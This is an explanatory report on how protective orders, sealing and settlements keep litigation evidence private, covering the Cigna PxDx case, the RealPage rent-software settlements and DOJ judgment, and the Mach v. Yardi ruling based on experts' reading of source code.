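At this stage Drozd had to assume the allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors actually did.

One plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, kept his ERISA claim but lost his California claim because he had sued too late. His complaint mentioned a 2016 denial letter that referred to PxDx, although he said he learned about the system only from ProPublica. A month after the ruling, Cigna denied sending him that letter. By August 2026, both sides' filings named only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh as plaintiffs.

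### A memo's path through the protective order

Lawyers for the two sides wrote the protective order together, which makes it a "stipulated" order, and Magistrate Judge Chi Soo Kim approved it in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) sets out its terms. Suppose a Cigna manager wrote a memo in 2019 in which he proposed adding a blood test to the PxDx list and estimated how many claims Cigna would deny, how much it would save and how few patients would appeal. Cigna's lawyers find the memo in a search and have to produce it.

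First, Cigna's lawyers decide, without a judge, whether to mark the document. They may stamp it "Confidential" if they believe in good faith that it contains trade secrets, proprietary business information or private details about a person, or "Attorneys' eyes only" if they believe a competitor who saw it could do Cigna significant commercial harm. Cigna would very likely use the first stamp and might try the second, arguing that a rival could learn which tests are worth denying. The order requires the lawyers to mark only the parts that qualify, but nobody checks the markings unless someone objects.

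The stamp determines who may read the memo:

| Reader | Confidential | Attorneys' eyes only |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the case and their staff | Yes | Yes |
| The judge and court staff | Yes | Yes |
| Experts who sign a promise to obey the order | Yes | Yes |
| Witnesses who sign, to prepare or give testimony | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiffs who sign and need it for the case | Yes | Generally no |
| Reporters, regulators and other patients' lawyers | No | No |

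If a plaintiffs' lawyer questions the manager about the memo in a deposition, everyone must at first treat the whole transcript as attorneys' eyes only. Cigna has 30 business days after receiving the transcript to choose which parts to mark.

The plaintiffs' side may use the memo only in this lawsuit. A lawyer who thinks it shows a violation of California insurance law can't send it to the state regulator or use it to start another case. If someone in another lawsuit subpoenas the memo from her, she must notify Cigna, which can ask the court there to protect it. The order doesn't cover information that is already public or that someone obtains lawfully elsewhere, so ProPublica can keep publishing the nerve-test estimates even if Cigna has produced the same presentation stamped confidential.

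If the plaintiffs' lawyers think Cigna shouldn't have marked the memo, they must write to Cigna with their reasons and then discuss the matter. If Cigna won't remove the stamp, it stays unless the lawyers take the dispute to the judge within 15 business days of Cigna's final answer.

If the lawyers later want to attach the memo to a motion, they can't file it publicly without Cigna's permission or a court order, but they can ask to file it under seal. A judge has to authorize sealing that particular document, even though Cigna has already stamped it. A separate agreement or order will govern how the memo is handled at trial.

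Once the case and any appeals are over, each side has 45 days to return or destroy the other's protected documents and confirm in writing that it has. The lawyers may keep an archive of court papers, transcripts, exhibits and expert reports. If the memo was an exhibit, they can keep their copy but still can't show it to anyone.

When Kim approved the order, she clarified that the court will not oversee it after the case closes. The duty of confidentiality continues after that, so anyone who wants a judge to relax it would be wise to ask while the case is still open.

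### Good cause and the stricter test for sealing

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge issue a protective order for "good cause", for example to protect trade secrets or to spare someone embarrassment or undue expense. The party that wants the order is supposed to point to a specific harm. Judges have broad discretion over these orders, partly because of *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, in which the Supreme Court let a judge stop two newspapers from publishing what they had learned in discovery. The Court reasoned that the rules let litigants demand so much information that judges need a way to prevent its misuse.

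Without a protective order, a party that receives a document in discovery can usually publish or share it. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, therefore argues that a company must justify secrecy for each piece of information. It adds that the two sides can't waive the good-cause requirement by agreeing to an order.

Sealing a document filed with the court is harder, at least in principle. A party must show a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge must explain the reasons for sealing each document, according to an abstract on LexBlog. Filed papers may influence a judge's decision, and the public has an interest in seeing the basis for that decision.

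In California's federal courts, the test also depends on the motion. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016) that a party needs compelling reasons to seal papers attached to a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits. Good cause is enough for other motions, including most discovery disputes. Cigna could probably keep the imagined memo sealed if the plaintiffs attached it to a motion to compel. To seal it on a motion for summary judgment, Cigna would have to show something like a real trade secret, and embarrassment about the savings estimate would not be enough.

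### Arguments for and against secrecy

Companies argue that protective orders speed up discovery, because a company that trusts the other side to keep its documents private has less reason to fight over each one. eHealth, Humana, Aetna and other insurers and brokers made this argument in July 2026, in a fraud suit by the US government. They pointed out in *Defendants' Cross Motion for Protective Order* (2026) that discovery would include patients' health information, prices and profit margins, and that several of the defendants compete with one another. They also cited another case, in which a data breach at a Justice Department contractor exposed confidential documents from the insurer Anthem. Anthem heard about the breach nearly a month after the contractor noticed it.

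The government also wanted a protective order in that suit, partly to keep its own operations confidential, but it objected to a definition that covered any confidential "commercial information". The companies said it feared that they would mark too much material as confidential and that requests to seal would multiply. The Cigna order's phrase "proprietary business information" seems about as broad, and most internal memos would fit it.

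Critics of protective orders worry about the people who never see the documents. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) opens with General Motors' faulty ignition switch, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device and the painkiller OxyContin as cases where protective orders hid serious dangers from the public. Lawyers for early victims had evidence that could have helped regulators and later victims, but the orders barred them from sharing it. The legal scholar Gustavo Ribeiro adds that secrecy keeps the public from correcting what partisan lawyers get wrong.

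The companies' strongest argument for secrecy is that it protects patients' records, which almost nobody wants published. But that does little to justify keeping secret a memo about expected denials that names no patients. A judge could protect the records and current prices but not such memos. This would probably lead to more disputes over individual documents, causing the delay the companies warn about.

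### How often judges refuse

Engstrom and colleagues used software to search 2.2 million federal cases filed between 2005 and 2012 and found that judges granted 95 to 97% of the protective orders that both sides had agreed on, according to Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project*. They were testing the claims that protective orders were rare and that judges examined them closely. Many judges and academics had insisted on both for years, including before Congress, according to Stanford Law School's *New Data on an Old Problem* (2024).

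Engstrom and colleagues also read 300 orders, because a high approval rate could simply mean that lawyers propose only reasonable ones. In more than three-quarters of the orders, the judge had made no substantial change to what the parties wanted. They also report that most federal judges never rejected a joint request during the study period. Endo's *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* examined 100 proposed orders from January 2018 and concluded that courts regularly approve terms that favor secrecy too much. Both studies used data from years before the Cigna case, but the Cigna order fits the pattern, since Kim approved the parties' text with a single clarification.

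Judges are reluctant to disturb an agreed protective order when both sides say it will help discovery, according to a Jotwell review of the Stanford study. Neither side has much reason to object, since the company wants privacy and the plaintiffs want documents quickly. The people who might benefit from publication usually don't know the order exists.

Judges may also be less strict about sealing than the rules suggest. A later study by Nora Freeman Engstrom and others covers more than 2 million federal civil cases. ELS Blog's summary of the study, *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026), calls the law of sealing "famously strict, at least on paper" and reports that the data cast doubt on how it works in practice.

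### Ways to get documents out

The simplest remedy is to challenge a document's confidentiality marking. In the Cigna case, even someone outside the lawsuit may do this, but outsiders can't easily challenge the marking on a memo they have never heard of. The plaintiffs' lawyers can see the memo, but they work for their clients, and time spent making it public may not help win the case. They are more likely to challenge a marking that hinders their work, such as one that stops a client from reading a document.

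Reporters can also intervene, or join a lawsuit for a limited purpose, to ask the judge to unseal papers or change the protective order. In a 1999 case brought by the *San Jose Mercury News*, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that outsiders may seek access to court records this way. The Cigna order preserves the right of "any person" to ask for changes. A newspaper's chances are much better once a document is in the court file, because the stricter sealing test then applies and the public docket shows that something is missing. In the Cigna case, documents could enter the file when the plaintiffs ask for class certification. In August 2026, the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for that brief.

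Some protective orders include a sharing clause, which lets lawyers in similar cases see the documents if they agree to the same rules. Such a clause saves the next plaintiff from repeating the search and makes it harder for a company to give different answers in different courts. Even without one, a later plaintiff can ask the first court to change its order. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), another dispute over how an insurer reviewed medical claims, the Ninth Circuit said it strongly favors giving such plaintiffs access.

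The Cigna order has no sharing clause, but the parties have arranged something similar. In *Snyder v. Cigna*, a second proposed class action over PxDx, discovery began in Connecticut in March 2024, more than a year before it did in California. The two sides in California agreed to search the same employees' files with the same search terms as in Connecticut. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2025) also lets Cigna use one sample of documents to check the search for both cases. In March 2026, they agreed that each Cigna witness would testify only once for both lawsuits. This also saves Cigna work, which may be why it consented. A patient who sued over PxDx in a third court would need Cigna's consent or a judge's order to get a similar arrangement.

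## RealPage's rent software and the effect of settlements

A document under a protective order can still become public at trial or in a judge's ruling, but a settlement usually prevents that. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Lawsuits over the software have won renters about $360 million and led to a federal judgment that restricts how it works, but no court has decided whether it raised anyone's rent.

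In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords, accusing them of using the software to fix rents. Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Nashville took charge of the cases as multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles discovery and other pretrial work for many similar lawsuits. The Justice Department and a group of states filed a separate case in North Carolina in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. Washington, DC, and several states outside that group have their own lawsuits.

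### How the software recommended a rent

RealPage licenses three pricing products: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which the law required the department to file when it settled with RealPage, describes how they worked. This is the department's account, but RealPage accepted similar technical definitions in the judgment it negotiated, so the two sides probably agree on the main components.

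Suppose a landlord in Charlotte had 40 identical two-bedroom apartments. RealPage calls such a group a floor plan. AIRM would have priced it roughly like this:

1. AIRM drew on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections. It pulled them from the programs that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases, including RealPage's own OneSite. Competing landlords' records went in too. Anyone can look up the rent that a rival building advertises, but not the discount it gave its last tenant or how many of its leases end in June.
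2. RealPage used private data from many landlords to train three models. AI Demand predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment. AI Supply I predicts whether a current tenant will renew, before the landlord has approved a renewal offer. AI Supply II makes the same prediction once the landlord has approved one.
3. AIRM combined these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand for the 40 apartments. If the building had less than two years of its own records, AIRM could fill the gap with another property's data.
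4. The software set a target for how many apartments to lease by a certain date. If it cut the target from ten to eight, it could recommend a higher rent, because the landlord had fewer apartments to fill.
5. It compared the rent with a minimum and maximum drawn from competitors' prices.
6. It applied "guardrails", rules that could override the model. One limited how far the recommendation could move from the previous day's. Another raised the rent once the floor plan reached its target occupancy.

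The government's complaint alleges that the software treated the minimum as a "hard floor" and the maximum as a "soft ceiling". If competing buildings charged between $1,800 and $2,200, the software would not recommend less than $1,800, even if the Charlotte landlord had a lot of empty apartments, but it could recommend more than $2,200. If most landlords in an area used the software, few would ever get a recommendation to undercut the rest.

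YieldStar also used competitors' private data to make recommendations. LRO relied on the data landlords entered, which sometimes included nonpublic information. RealPage and landlords gathered more by calling and emailing competing buildings.

The landlord then had to accept or reject the recommendation, or could turn on auto-accept, which put the recommended rent into effect without review if it met preset limits. RealPage's pricing advisers worked with landlords on rents, occupancy and the software's settings. Competing landlords also met at RealPage's user groups. According to the government, they discussed pricing strategies and market trends there using nonpublic data.

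### RealPage's defense

RealPage denies any wrongdoing. Its customers can reject a recommendation, and its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, says the software helps them make "informed, independent decisions". The company also says its data historically pushed rents lower, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). That is possible, because an empty apartment earns nothing and a good forecast might lead a landlord to cut the rent sooner. But a hard floor, if it worked as the government alleges, would have limited those cuts.

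Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's rent recommendations, a figure that The Real Deal's *RealPage algorithm could be driving up rents* (2022) repeated. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't prove price fixing, since people also follow good advice. A much lower rate wouldn't rule out price fixing, because a landlord who rejects a recommended $2,050 and charges $2,040 has still started from a number that the software calculated with her rivals' data.

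Landlords' freedom to reject RealPage's recommendations bears directly on the claim that they agreed to align their prices. It is a much weaker response to the claim that they unlawfully shared private information, because the software had already used that information by the time a landlord rejected a recommendation.

Usage logs could show how often landlords overrode the software and by how much. Experts could also compare rents at buildings that used it with rents at similar buildings that didn't. At a trial, each side would have presented this kind of analysis and questioned the other's experts in public.

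### Where the facts came from

In October 2022, ProPublica published *Rent Going Up?*, an investigation by Vogell, Coryne and Little. It opens with a marketing video that RealPage executives made at a conference in Nashville. One of them mentioned that rents had recently risen by as much as 14.5% and asked what role the software had played. His colleague Andrew Bowen answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

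The reporters also talked to former employees and tenants, who could see only the results. ProPublica described a Boston renter, Kaylee Hutchinson, whose landlord raised her rent days into the first pandemic lockdowns. When she objected, the building's staff told her the market rate was 6.5% above her current rent. A few weeks later, she saw a newly vacant apartment in the same building advertised for less.

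The public learned of RealPage's internal language mainly through the Justice Department's complaint. According to the department, RealPage and landlords used the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" to explain that AIRM and YieldStar would move a building's prices in line with the top and bottom of the market. The complaint also quotes a landlord who called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing".

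The department must have collected the documents behind its original complaint before it sued, because it hadn't yet had any discovery in its own case. It probably used civil investigative demands, though companies sometimes hand over documents voluntarily. Under federal law, it could also have demanded material that the renters' lawyers had obtained. It is therefore uncertain how the department got each document it quoted, but the public could read the quotations because the government chose to include them in its complaint.

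There is no good evidence that any of these quotations came from private discovery in Nashville. The renters filed their first complaints before discovery began, so they too had to rely on other sources. Their lawyers may since have seen much more than the public has. The defendants have also used discovery. In February 2026, over renters' objections, Crenshaw refused to block subpoenas from RealPage and the landlord Equity Residential, according to Law360's *IN RE*, a chronology of the litigation.

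State investigators have another set of evidence. In October 2025, Kentucky, Maryland and New Jersey told Crenshaw that their own cases had "advanced beyond the MDL [multidistrict litigation] in material ways" (*State AGs continue actions against RealPage landlords*, 2025). Bisnow reported that the investigators had found evidence of the landlords' involvement that the class action had not considered. The states also warned that defendants in both sets of cases might be withholding information (Vickers, 2025, *US states argue against RealPage settlement with private plaintiffs*). If the states were right, the renters' lawyers may have agreed on a settlement amount without some of the best evidence. The public can't judge whether this happened, because the reports of the filing don't describe the evidence, and DC filed its own statement under seal.

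### The settlements with renters

Most of the landlords settled in two batches. Crenshaw gave preliminary approval to settlements worth $141.8 million in November 2025, and in May 2026 the renters asked him to approve more than $218 million from other landlords. Three companies agreed to pay about three-quarters of the second batch, two of them $53 million each and the third $56 million.

The settlements total $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. They cover people who paid rent between October 18, 2018, and November 21, 2025, at a property licensed to use RealPage's pricing software. These renters have until January 29, 2027, to file a claim. According to the website, the court has not decided who is right. The settling landlords deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business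 practices.

Crenshaw gave the settlements final approval in October 2026. Her order dismisses the lawsuit only "as to the Settling Defendants", although Strupp (2026), who quotes it in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, treats the whole case as over. RealPage is not on the website's list of those defendants, so it had apparently not settled with the renters at that point.

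Another agreement may be coming. That autumn, Crenshaw turned down a renewed request from state attorneys general to join settlement negotiations, but said he would consider their objections to the terms. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* does not name the negotiating defendants.

### The federal judgment against RealPage

The Justice Department and RealPage announced their settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no financial penalty, as Real Estate News reported in *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets these main limits on the software:

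| Part of the software | What the judgment requires |
|---|---|
| Making a recommendation | No nonpublic data from competing landlords, with two exceptions |
| Training the models | Competitors' nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Competitors' private rents | RealPage may use them only to train AI Supply II |
| Location | The three current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models may not distinguish areas within the country |
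| Market minimum and maximum | Recommendations must be able to go as far below the minimum as above the maximum |
| Limits on daily changes | The same percentage up and down, which the landlord chooses |
| Auto-accept | Each landlord must set her own limits |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage may not obstruct it or reward landlords for accepting |

One exception allows data from a building with a different owner to be used for a building without enough history, but only if the data come from another metropolitan area and only until the building has two years of its own records. The other allows limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024. Pricing advisers may no longer share one landlord's private data with another when they recommend rents, and must confirm under oath that they have complied.

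These terms tell the public something about the software's design, since nobody would have negotiated a rule about AI Supply II if the model didn't exist. They reveal much less about the software's objective. For example, a ban on artificially lowering the leasing target doesn't prove that RealPage lowered targets to raise rents.

RealPage has presented the judgment as an endorsement. In a statement the company published, its lawyer Stephen Weissman thanked the department for its willingness to "bless the legality" of RealPage's product changes. This is a generous interpretation, because the two sides agreed to the judgment "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law". The department can also ask the court for more restrictions within five years if it decides that the current ones have not fixed the problem.

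Some people wanted the government to get more from the settlement. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government defended the settlement in May against criticism from a group that favors stronger antitrust enforcement.

### A monitor who reports in private

The judgment also provides for a court-appointed monitor, an outsider who checks whether RealPage is obeying the judgment. The Justice Department selects the monitor and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months.

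RealPage must give the monitor access to its staff and records, subject to protection for privileged and confidential material. The monitor can inspect the source code and documents on how RealPage trains its models and how the models determine prices. Employees may disclose anything to the monitor without reprisal. This is much deeper access to an algorithm's design than the plaintiffs got in the UnitedHealth case, where the judge refused to order disclosure of the source code.

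The monitor looks for violations of the new rules and has no duty to determine whether the old software raised rents between 2018 and 2025.

The monitor also reports each year to the Justice Department, not to the public. The department and the monitor may share the reports only within the executive branch, except in legal proceedings involving the government or where the law requires disclosure. Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request, but RealPage can mark what it submits as confidential commercial information. Those markings last ten years unless the company justifies a longer period. The judgment expires after seven years, so the papers may still be withheld after the restrictions on the software have ended.

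### What remains in the state cases

The states' cases are the best remaining chance of a public trial, but settlements and delays have affected them too.

In July 2026, Crenshaw refused to let the attorneys general of DC, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State intervene in the renters' settlements. MLex's *State AGs denied intervention in US private settlements with property managers* (2026) quotes him calling their reading of the agreements "incomplete, if not erroneous". Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but that the settlements bar their claims on behalf of residents. Defendants could argue that broad discovery is no longer proportional now that less money is at stake. The states could answer that courts must also weigh the importance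 of the issues when judging proportionality.

DC's case against RealPage and several landlords was the closest to trial. A jury was due to hear it on March 29, 2027, but a judge vacated the date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Settlements are also reducing the number of defendants. In September 2026, DC agreed to settle with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

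New Jersey's case is much further behind. In June 2026, a magistrate judge postponed the first scheduling conference and told the two sides to make a good-faith effort to narrow their differences, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Orders RealPage Parties To Renew Discovery Talks*. This was more than three and a half years after ProPublica published its investigation.

Nine states that sued alongside the Justice Department in North Carolina did not join its settlement with RealPage. They have settled with two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) gives a typical reason for settling, which is to avoid the "delay, expense, inconvenience, and uncertainty of protracted litigation". RealPage argues that the federal settlement makes the states' remaining antitrust claims moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide.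 In September, the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

### What the settlements leave unknown

When the Justice Department settles an antitrust case, a judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. Federal law lists several factors to consider, including the public benefit, "if any", of deciding the issues at trial. Learning how an algorithm worked could count as such a benefit. But judges give the government broad discretion, and the department told the court that its settlement would avoid the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial.

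The argument for settling is reasonable. A trial and appeals could have taken years, with no judgment restricting the software in the meantime, and the government might have lost. The settlement gave renters those restrictions sooner, but it didn't produce sworn public testimony from the people who built the software or a judge's findings on what it did.

The lack of findings also makes other cases harder. If the government wins an antitrust case at trial, people who sue later can use the judgment as prima facie evidence, which establishes a point unless the defendant rebuts it. A settlement reached before any testimony doesn't have that effect. The renters and states still suing RealPage therefore have to prove for themselves how the software worked.

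RealPage agreed to a cooperation clause. If it settles with all the states that were suing alongside the Justice Department, it must help with the department's case against the remaining landlords. It would then have to make up to 25 employees available for as much as 100 hours of interviews, provide witnesses, and hand over documents within 30 days of a request. Greystar's federal settlement contains a similar clause, according to the Federal Register (2025).

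A cooperation clause can be very useful to the plaintiff who negotiated it, because RealPage's engineers could explain in an afternoon what an outside expert might take weeks to work out from the code. But RealPage owes this cooperation only to the federal government, and the dispute with the states in September suggests that the condition had not yet been met. The public would benefit only if the evidence appeared in a court filing or at a trial. Each landlord that settles makes a trial less likely, and the clause has no further use once all of them have settled.

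The documents normally stay confidential after a settlement. If the protective order in Nashville is like the one in the Cigna case, the lawyers will eventually have to return or destroy most of what they received. A researcher in 2035 who wants to know why RealPage gave its software a hard floor may have little to read besides the complaints and settlement papers.

### Settlements that opened the files

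A settlement can also make documents public if one side bargains for that. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the large tobacco companies in 1994. They spent years fighting for internal papers, including thousands that the companies claimed were privileged. The companies settled in May 1998, after more than three months of trial, and agreed to keep a document depository in Minneapolis open to the public.

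That November, 46 states reached a national settlement with the tobacco industry. It required the companies to keep their documents online at their own expense until 2010. Both sides also agreed to support lifting protective orders on documents that the companies no longer claimed were privileged, trade secrets or otherwise confidential. The University of California, San Francisco, built a permanent archive, which now holds millions of documents. Researchers have used them to study what the companies knew about nicotine and cancer and how they marketed cigarettes to teenagers.

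Lawsuits over opioid painkillers produced a similar archive. The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised Purdue Pharma on selling OxyContin, agreed to publish documents about its opioid work when it settled with nearly all the states in 2021. The drug maker Mallinckrodt agreed to the publication of its documents as part of the bankruptcy deal that resolved the claims against it. The University of California, San Francisco, and Johns Hopkins University put the documents online in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which opened in 2021. McKinsey released more than 100,000 documents, and Mallinckrodt released more than a million.

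State governments helped obtain both archives, and they had reasons to want publication as well as money. Lawyers in a private class action represent people who mostly want compensation. Insisting on an archive might reduce that compensation, because a company may offer less if it also has to publish its emails.

An archive of rent-software documents would need to exclude at least recent leases and occupancy figures, because competing landlords could use them to coordinate prices, which the lawsuits are meant to stop. It could still include older papers, such as a memo from 2019 on why RealPage designed the hard floor or old instructions to pricing advisers, since these would give landlords no current data. The states still suing RealPage could ask for such papers as part of any settlement. RealPage may well refuse, since it settled the federal case without publishing its files or paying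 a fine.

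## Yardi's rent software and the reading of its source code

RealPage settled with the Justice Department before any court decided how its software worked. Yardi Systems, a California company that sells a competing program called Revenue IQ, answered similar accusations by giving renters' lawyers its source code. A California judge ruled for Yardi in October 2025, largely because of what experts found in that code. A year later, a federal judge in Washington State let a similar lawsuit continue, although Yardi had relied on the same evidence.

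### An agreement to settle one question first

Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney filed *Mach v. Yardi*, a proposed class action on behalf of renters, in Alameda County, California, on February 8, 2024. They sued Yardi and several companies that own or manage apartments, alleging a "give to get" deal. According to the complaint, each landlord gave Yardi its confidential rent roll, the list of what its tenants pay, knowing that Yardi would use it to price competitors' apartments, and in return got recommendations that drew on the competitors' records.

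In October 2024, the two sides agreed to phased discovery, in which the parties investigate one issue and leave the rest until the judge has ruled on it. According to Judge Michael Markman's order of October 6, 2025, the issue they chose was whether and how Yardi used customers' pricing data "to inform, train, or otherwise calculate" its recommendations to other customers. Yardi (2025) says it had asked the court for a chance to show what the program does.

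UnitedHealth had also asked for two stages, and the judge in Minnesota refused. The question in *Mach* suited a first phase much better because it was narrow, engineers could answer most of it, and a "no" would defeat the renters' main theory. Finding out whether nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgment, however, required looking at training, pay and how the doctors worked.

### How experts inspect source code

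A company that worries about copying usually loads its source code onto a computer with no internet connection and puts the machine in a locked room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's experts book time there to read and search the code. They can take notes, but they can't copy the code to a drive or photograph the screen. If they need an extract for a report or a motion, they can ask for printed pages, up to the protective order's limit. The company learns the experts' names in advance and can object to them, as the defendants did in the Stability AI case.

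The arrangements in *Mach* may have been looser, since Markman wrote only that Yardi gave the plaintiffs "a copy" of the code. *New Ruling Clarifies Algorithmic Price-Fixing Antitrust Risk* (Cross, 2026) adds that the court also received the code. Either way, Markman relied on experts to explain it.

An expert can find out whether one landlord's records affect another's rent by starting at the line of code that produces the recommended rent and working backward. Each number in the calculation comes from a setting, a database or an earlier calculation, and the expert traces it to its origin. If no path leads to other customers' records, the program can't use them. Running the program on test cases gives weaker evidence, because a test can miss a rule that applies only in unusual conditions.

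The expert needs the code for every version that matters to the lawsuit, though, and a company may have changed its program several times during the years the lawsuit covers. Yardi used to sell this one as RENTmaximizer. The expert may also need the code of other programs that supply it with data. For example, if engineers train a model elsewhere and copy the result into the pricing program as a short list of numbers, those numbers don't show whose records produced them.

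### What the experts found in Revenue IQ

Yardi's expert testified that landlords enter information into Revenue IQ, but that the program never shares one landlord's confidential prices with another or uses them to set another's rents. Markman agreed. He found that the program uses the information a landlord enters, such as a tenant's details, the number of bedrooms and the amenities, only for that landlord.

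Revenue IQ can take competing buildings into account. The landlord chooses them without suggestions from the software, typically picking three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment. Revenue IQ can then get information about those properties from two Yardi databases, RentCafe and Matrix. People looking for an apartment can also use RentCafe.

Yardi gets some of the rents in these databases by having agents call landlords and pretend to be looking for an apartment, which the plaintiffs called subterfuge. According to the order, the agents have instructions not to reveal that they work for Yardi or are preparing a survey.

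The complaint had already alleged that Yardi checked rents by calling property managers as "blind shoppers". Discovery confirmed the practice, revealed the instructions and connected the calls to the databases behind the recommendations. An expert who read only the code would have seen that the program looked up rents in a database, but not how Yardi had obtained them.

The plaintiffs argued that these calls let one customer's prices influence the rents recommended to another. Suppose an Oakland landlord accepts Revenue IQ's recommendation of $2,400 for a one-bedroom apartment. A Yardi agent calls, poses as a renter and hears that price. The owner across the street also uses Revenue IQ and has chosen the first building as a comparable property, so the $2,400 can influence her recommendation. But a real apartment hunter could have learned the same price. According to the Justice Department,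 RealPage's software drew on signed leases and renewal offers that callers could not see.

The plaintiffs also pointed to an option called the "predicted 30-day availability health rule", which estimates how many of a landlord's apartments will be available in 30 days. The rule starts with the building's own data and adjusts them for the season with nationwide coefficients, numbers that give some data more weight than others. The national trends it uses reflect many kinds of data, including prices. For example, if the Oakland landlord's records alone suggested that five apartments would be free, the rule might predict six in a month when tenants across the country tend to move and four in a month when fewer do.

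Markman did not explain whose records went into these national trends. If they included records from Yardi's customers, each customer contributed a little to the forecasts for all the others. In that case, Markman's finding that Revenue IQ "is not capable of using" landlords' data to price other landlords' apartments would be slightly too broad, because the question the parties had agreed on covered data that Yardi used to "train" its recommendations.

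The practical effect is probably small. A national trend reveals almost nothing about the building across the street, and even the federal judgment against RealPage lets the company train some models on competitors' private data if the data are old enough.

### Why the judge found no price-fixing agreement

The renters sued mainly under the Cartwright Act, California's antitrust law, and had to prove an agreement to fix prices. They alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a company they all deal with. Yardi would be the hub, and its contract with each landlord would be a spoke. The renters also had to prove that the landlords had an agreement with one another, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel.

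Markman found only ordinary software licenses between Yardi and the landlords, and no agreement among the landlords themselves. The telephone calls, though unflattering, helped Yardi, because its agents would have had no reason to trick landlords who had agreed to share their rents. He thought taking the information secretly was "the exact opposite" of a give-to-get scheme. He accepted the plaintiffs' point that a rent can be both public and commercially sensitive, but that didn't help them without an agreement to share it.

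The plaintiffs then argued instead that the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt the same algorithm to beat the market, and that it didn't matter what data the algorithm used. Markman ruled that the law did not support this. Competitors may buy the same software, and he had no evidence that these landlords had agreed to buy it together or to follow its advice.

He found support in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which the Ninth Circuit appeals court decided in August 2025, after the hearing in *Mach*. The case was about pricing software for hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The court held that hotels do not break federal antitrust law just by licensing the same software and following its recommendations. The software did not share hotels' confidential information. The court added that the hotels would have broken the law if they had all agreed to follow the recommendations.

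Markman also thought the new theory would probably need a different legal test. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal per se, so the plaintiff need not prove that it did harm. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm against benefit. Under that test, the renters would have had to show that the defendants had power over the whole California rental market, which he considered exceptionally difficult. He did not base his decision on this point.

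### How far the ruling clears Yardi

Markman wrote that Yardi's "forthright decision to produce its source code" was critical to answering the main questions. The blog Inside Class Actions describes *Mach* as the first case to test theories of algorithmic price fixing at summary judgment. Koenig (2025) reports in *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit* that Yardi's lawyers claim no earlier ruling had defeated such a case by examining the code itself.

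The case took 20 months from complaint to ruling, and the ruling came a year after the parties agreed on the question to be decided. That is quick compared with the UnitedHealth case, in which trial was about four years away when the plaintiffs sued. The code remains private, but the ruling gave the public a judge's description of the software, which the RealPage settlements have not done.

The decision was a complete legal victory for Yardi, but the factual finding is narrower than the "sweeping vindication" the company called it. Markman concluded that Revenue IQ does not take sensitive information "obtained by agreement" from one landlord and use it to price another's apartments. He did not decide whether Revenue IQ raised anyone's rent, because he did not need to. Yardi says the program works from public data and each customer's own data, but that description leaves out how its agents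 collect some of the public data.

*Mach* is also probably not typical of cases in which a company shows its code. A company whose code supports its defense has good reason to produce it early, while one whose code is damaging will resist for as long as the judge allows. But refusing isn't evidence of guilt, because a company may have real secrets to protect or the code may have little to do with the claims.

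The plaintiffs could have appealed, although Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, mentioned no appeal when it described the ruling around the end of March 2026.

### What the code could not show

If two landlords met at a conference and promised each other to accept every rent that Revenue IQ recommended, their agreement would be illegal, but the code would look the same as if they had never met. The code also doesn't show what a salesperson told a landlord, or whether a manager signed up because she had heard that her competitors had.

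| Question | Can the code answer it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can one landlord's records affect another's recommendation? | Yes, if experts have all of it | Database records can confirm the answer |
| How did Yardi collect competitors' rents? | No | Instructions to agents, testimony |
| How often did landlords accept the recommendations? | No | Usage logs |
| Why did landlords buy the program? | No | Sales presentations, emails, depositions |
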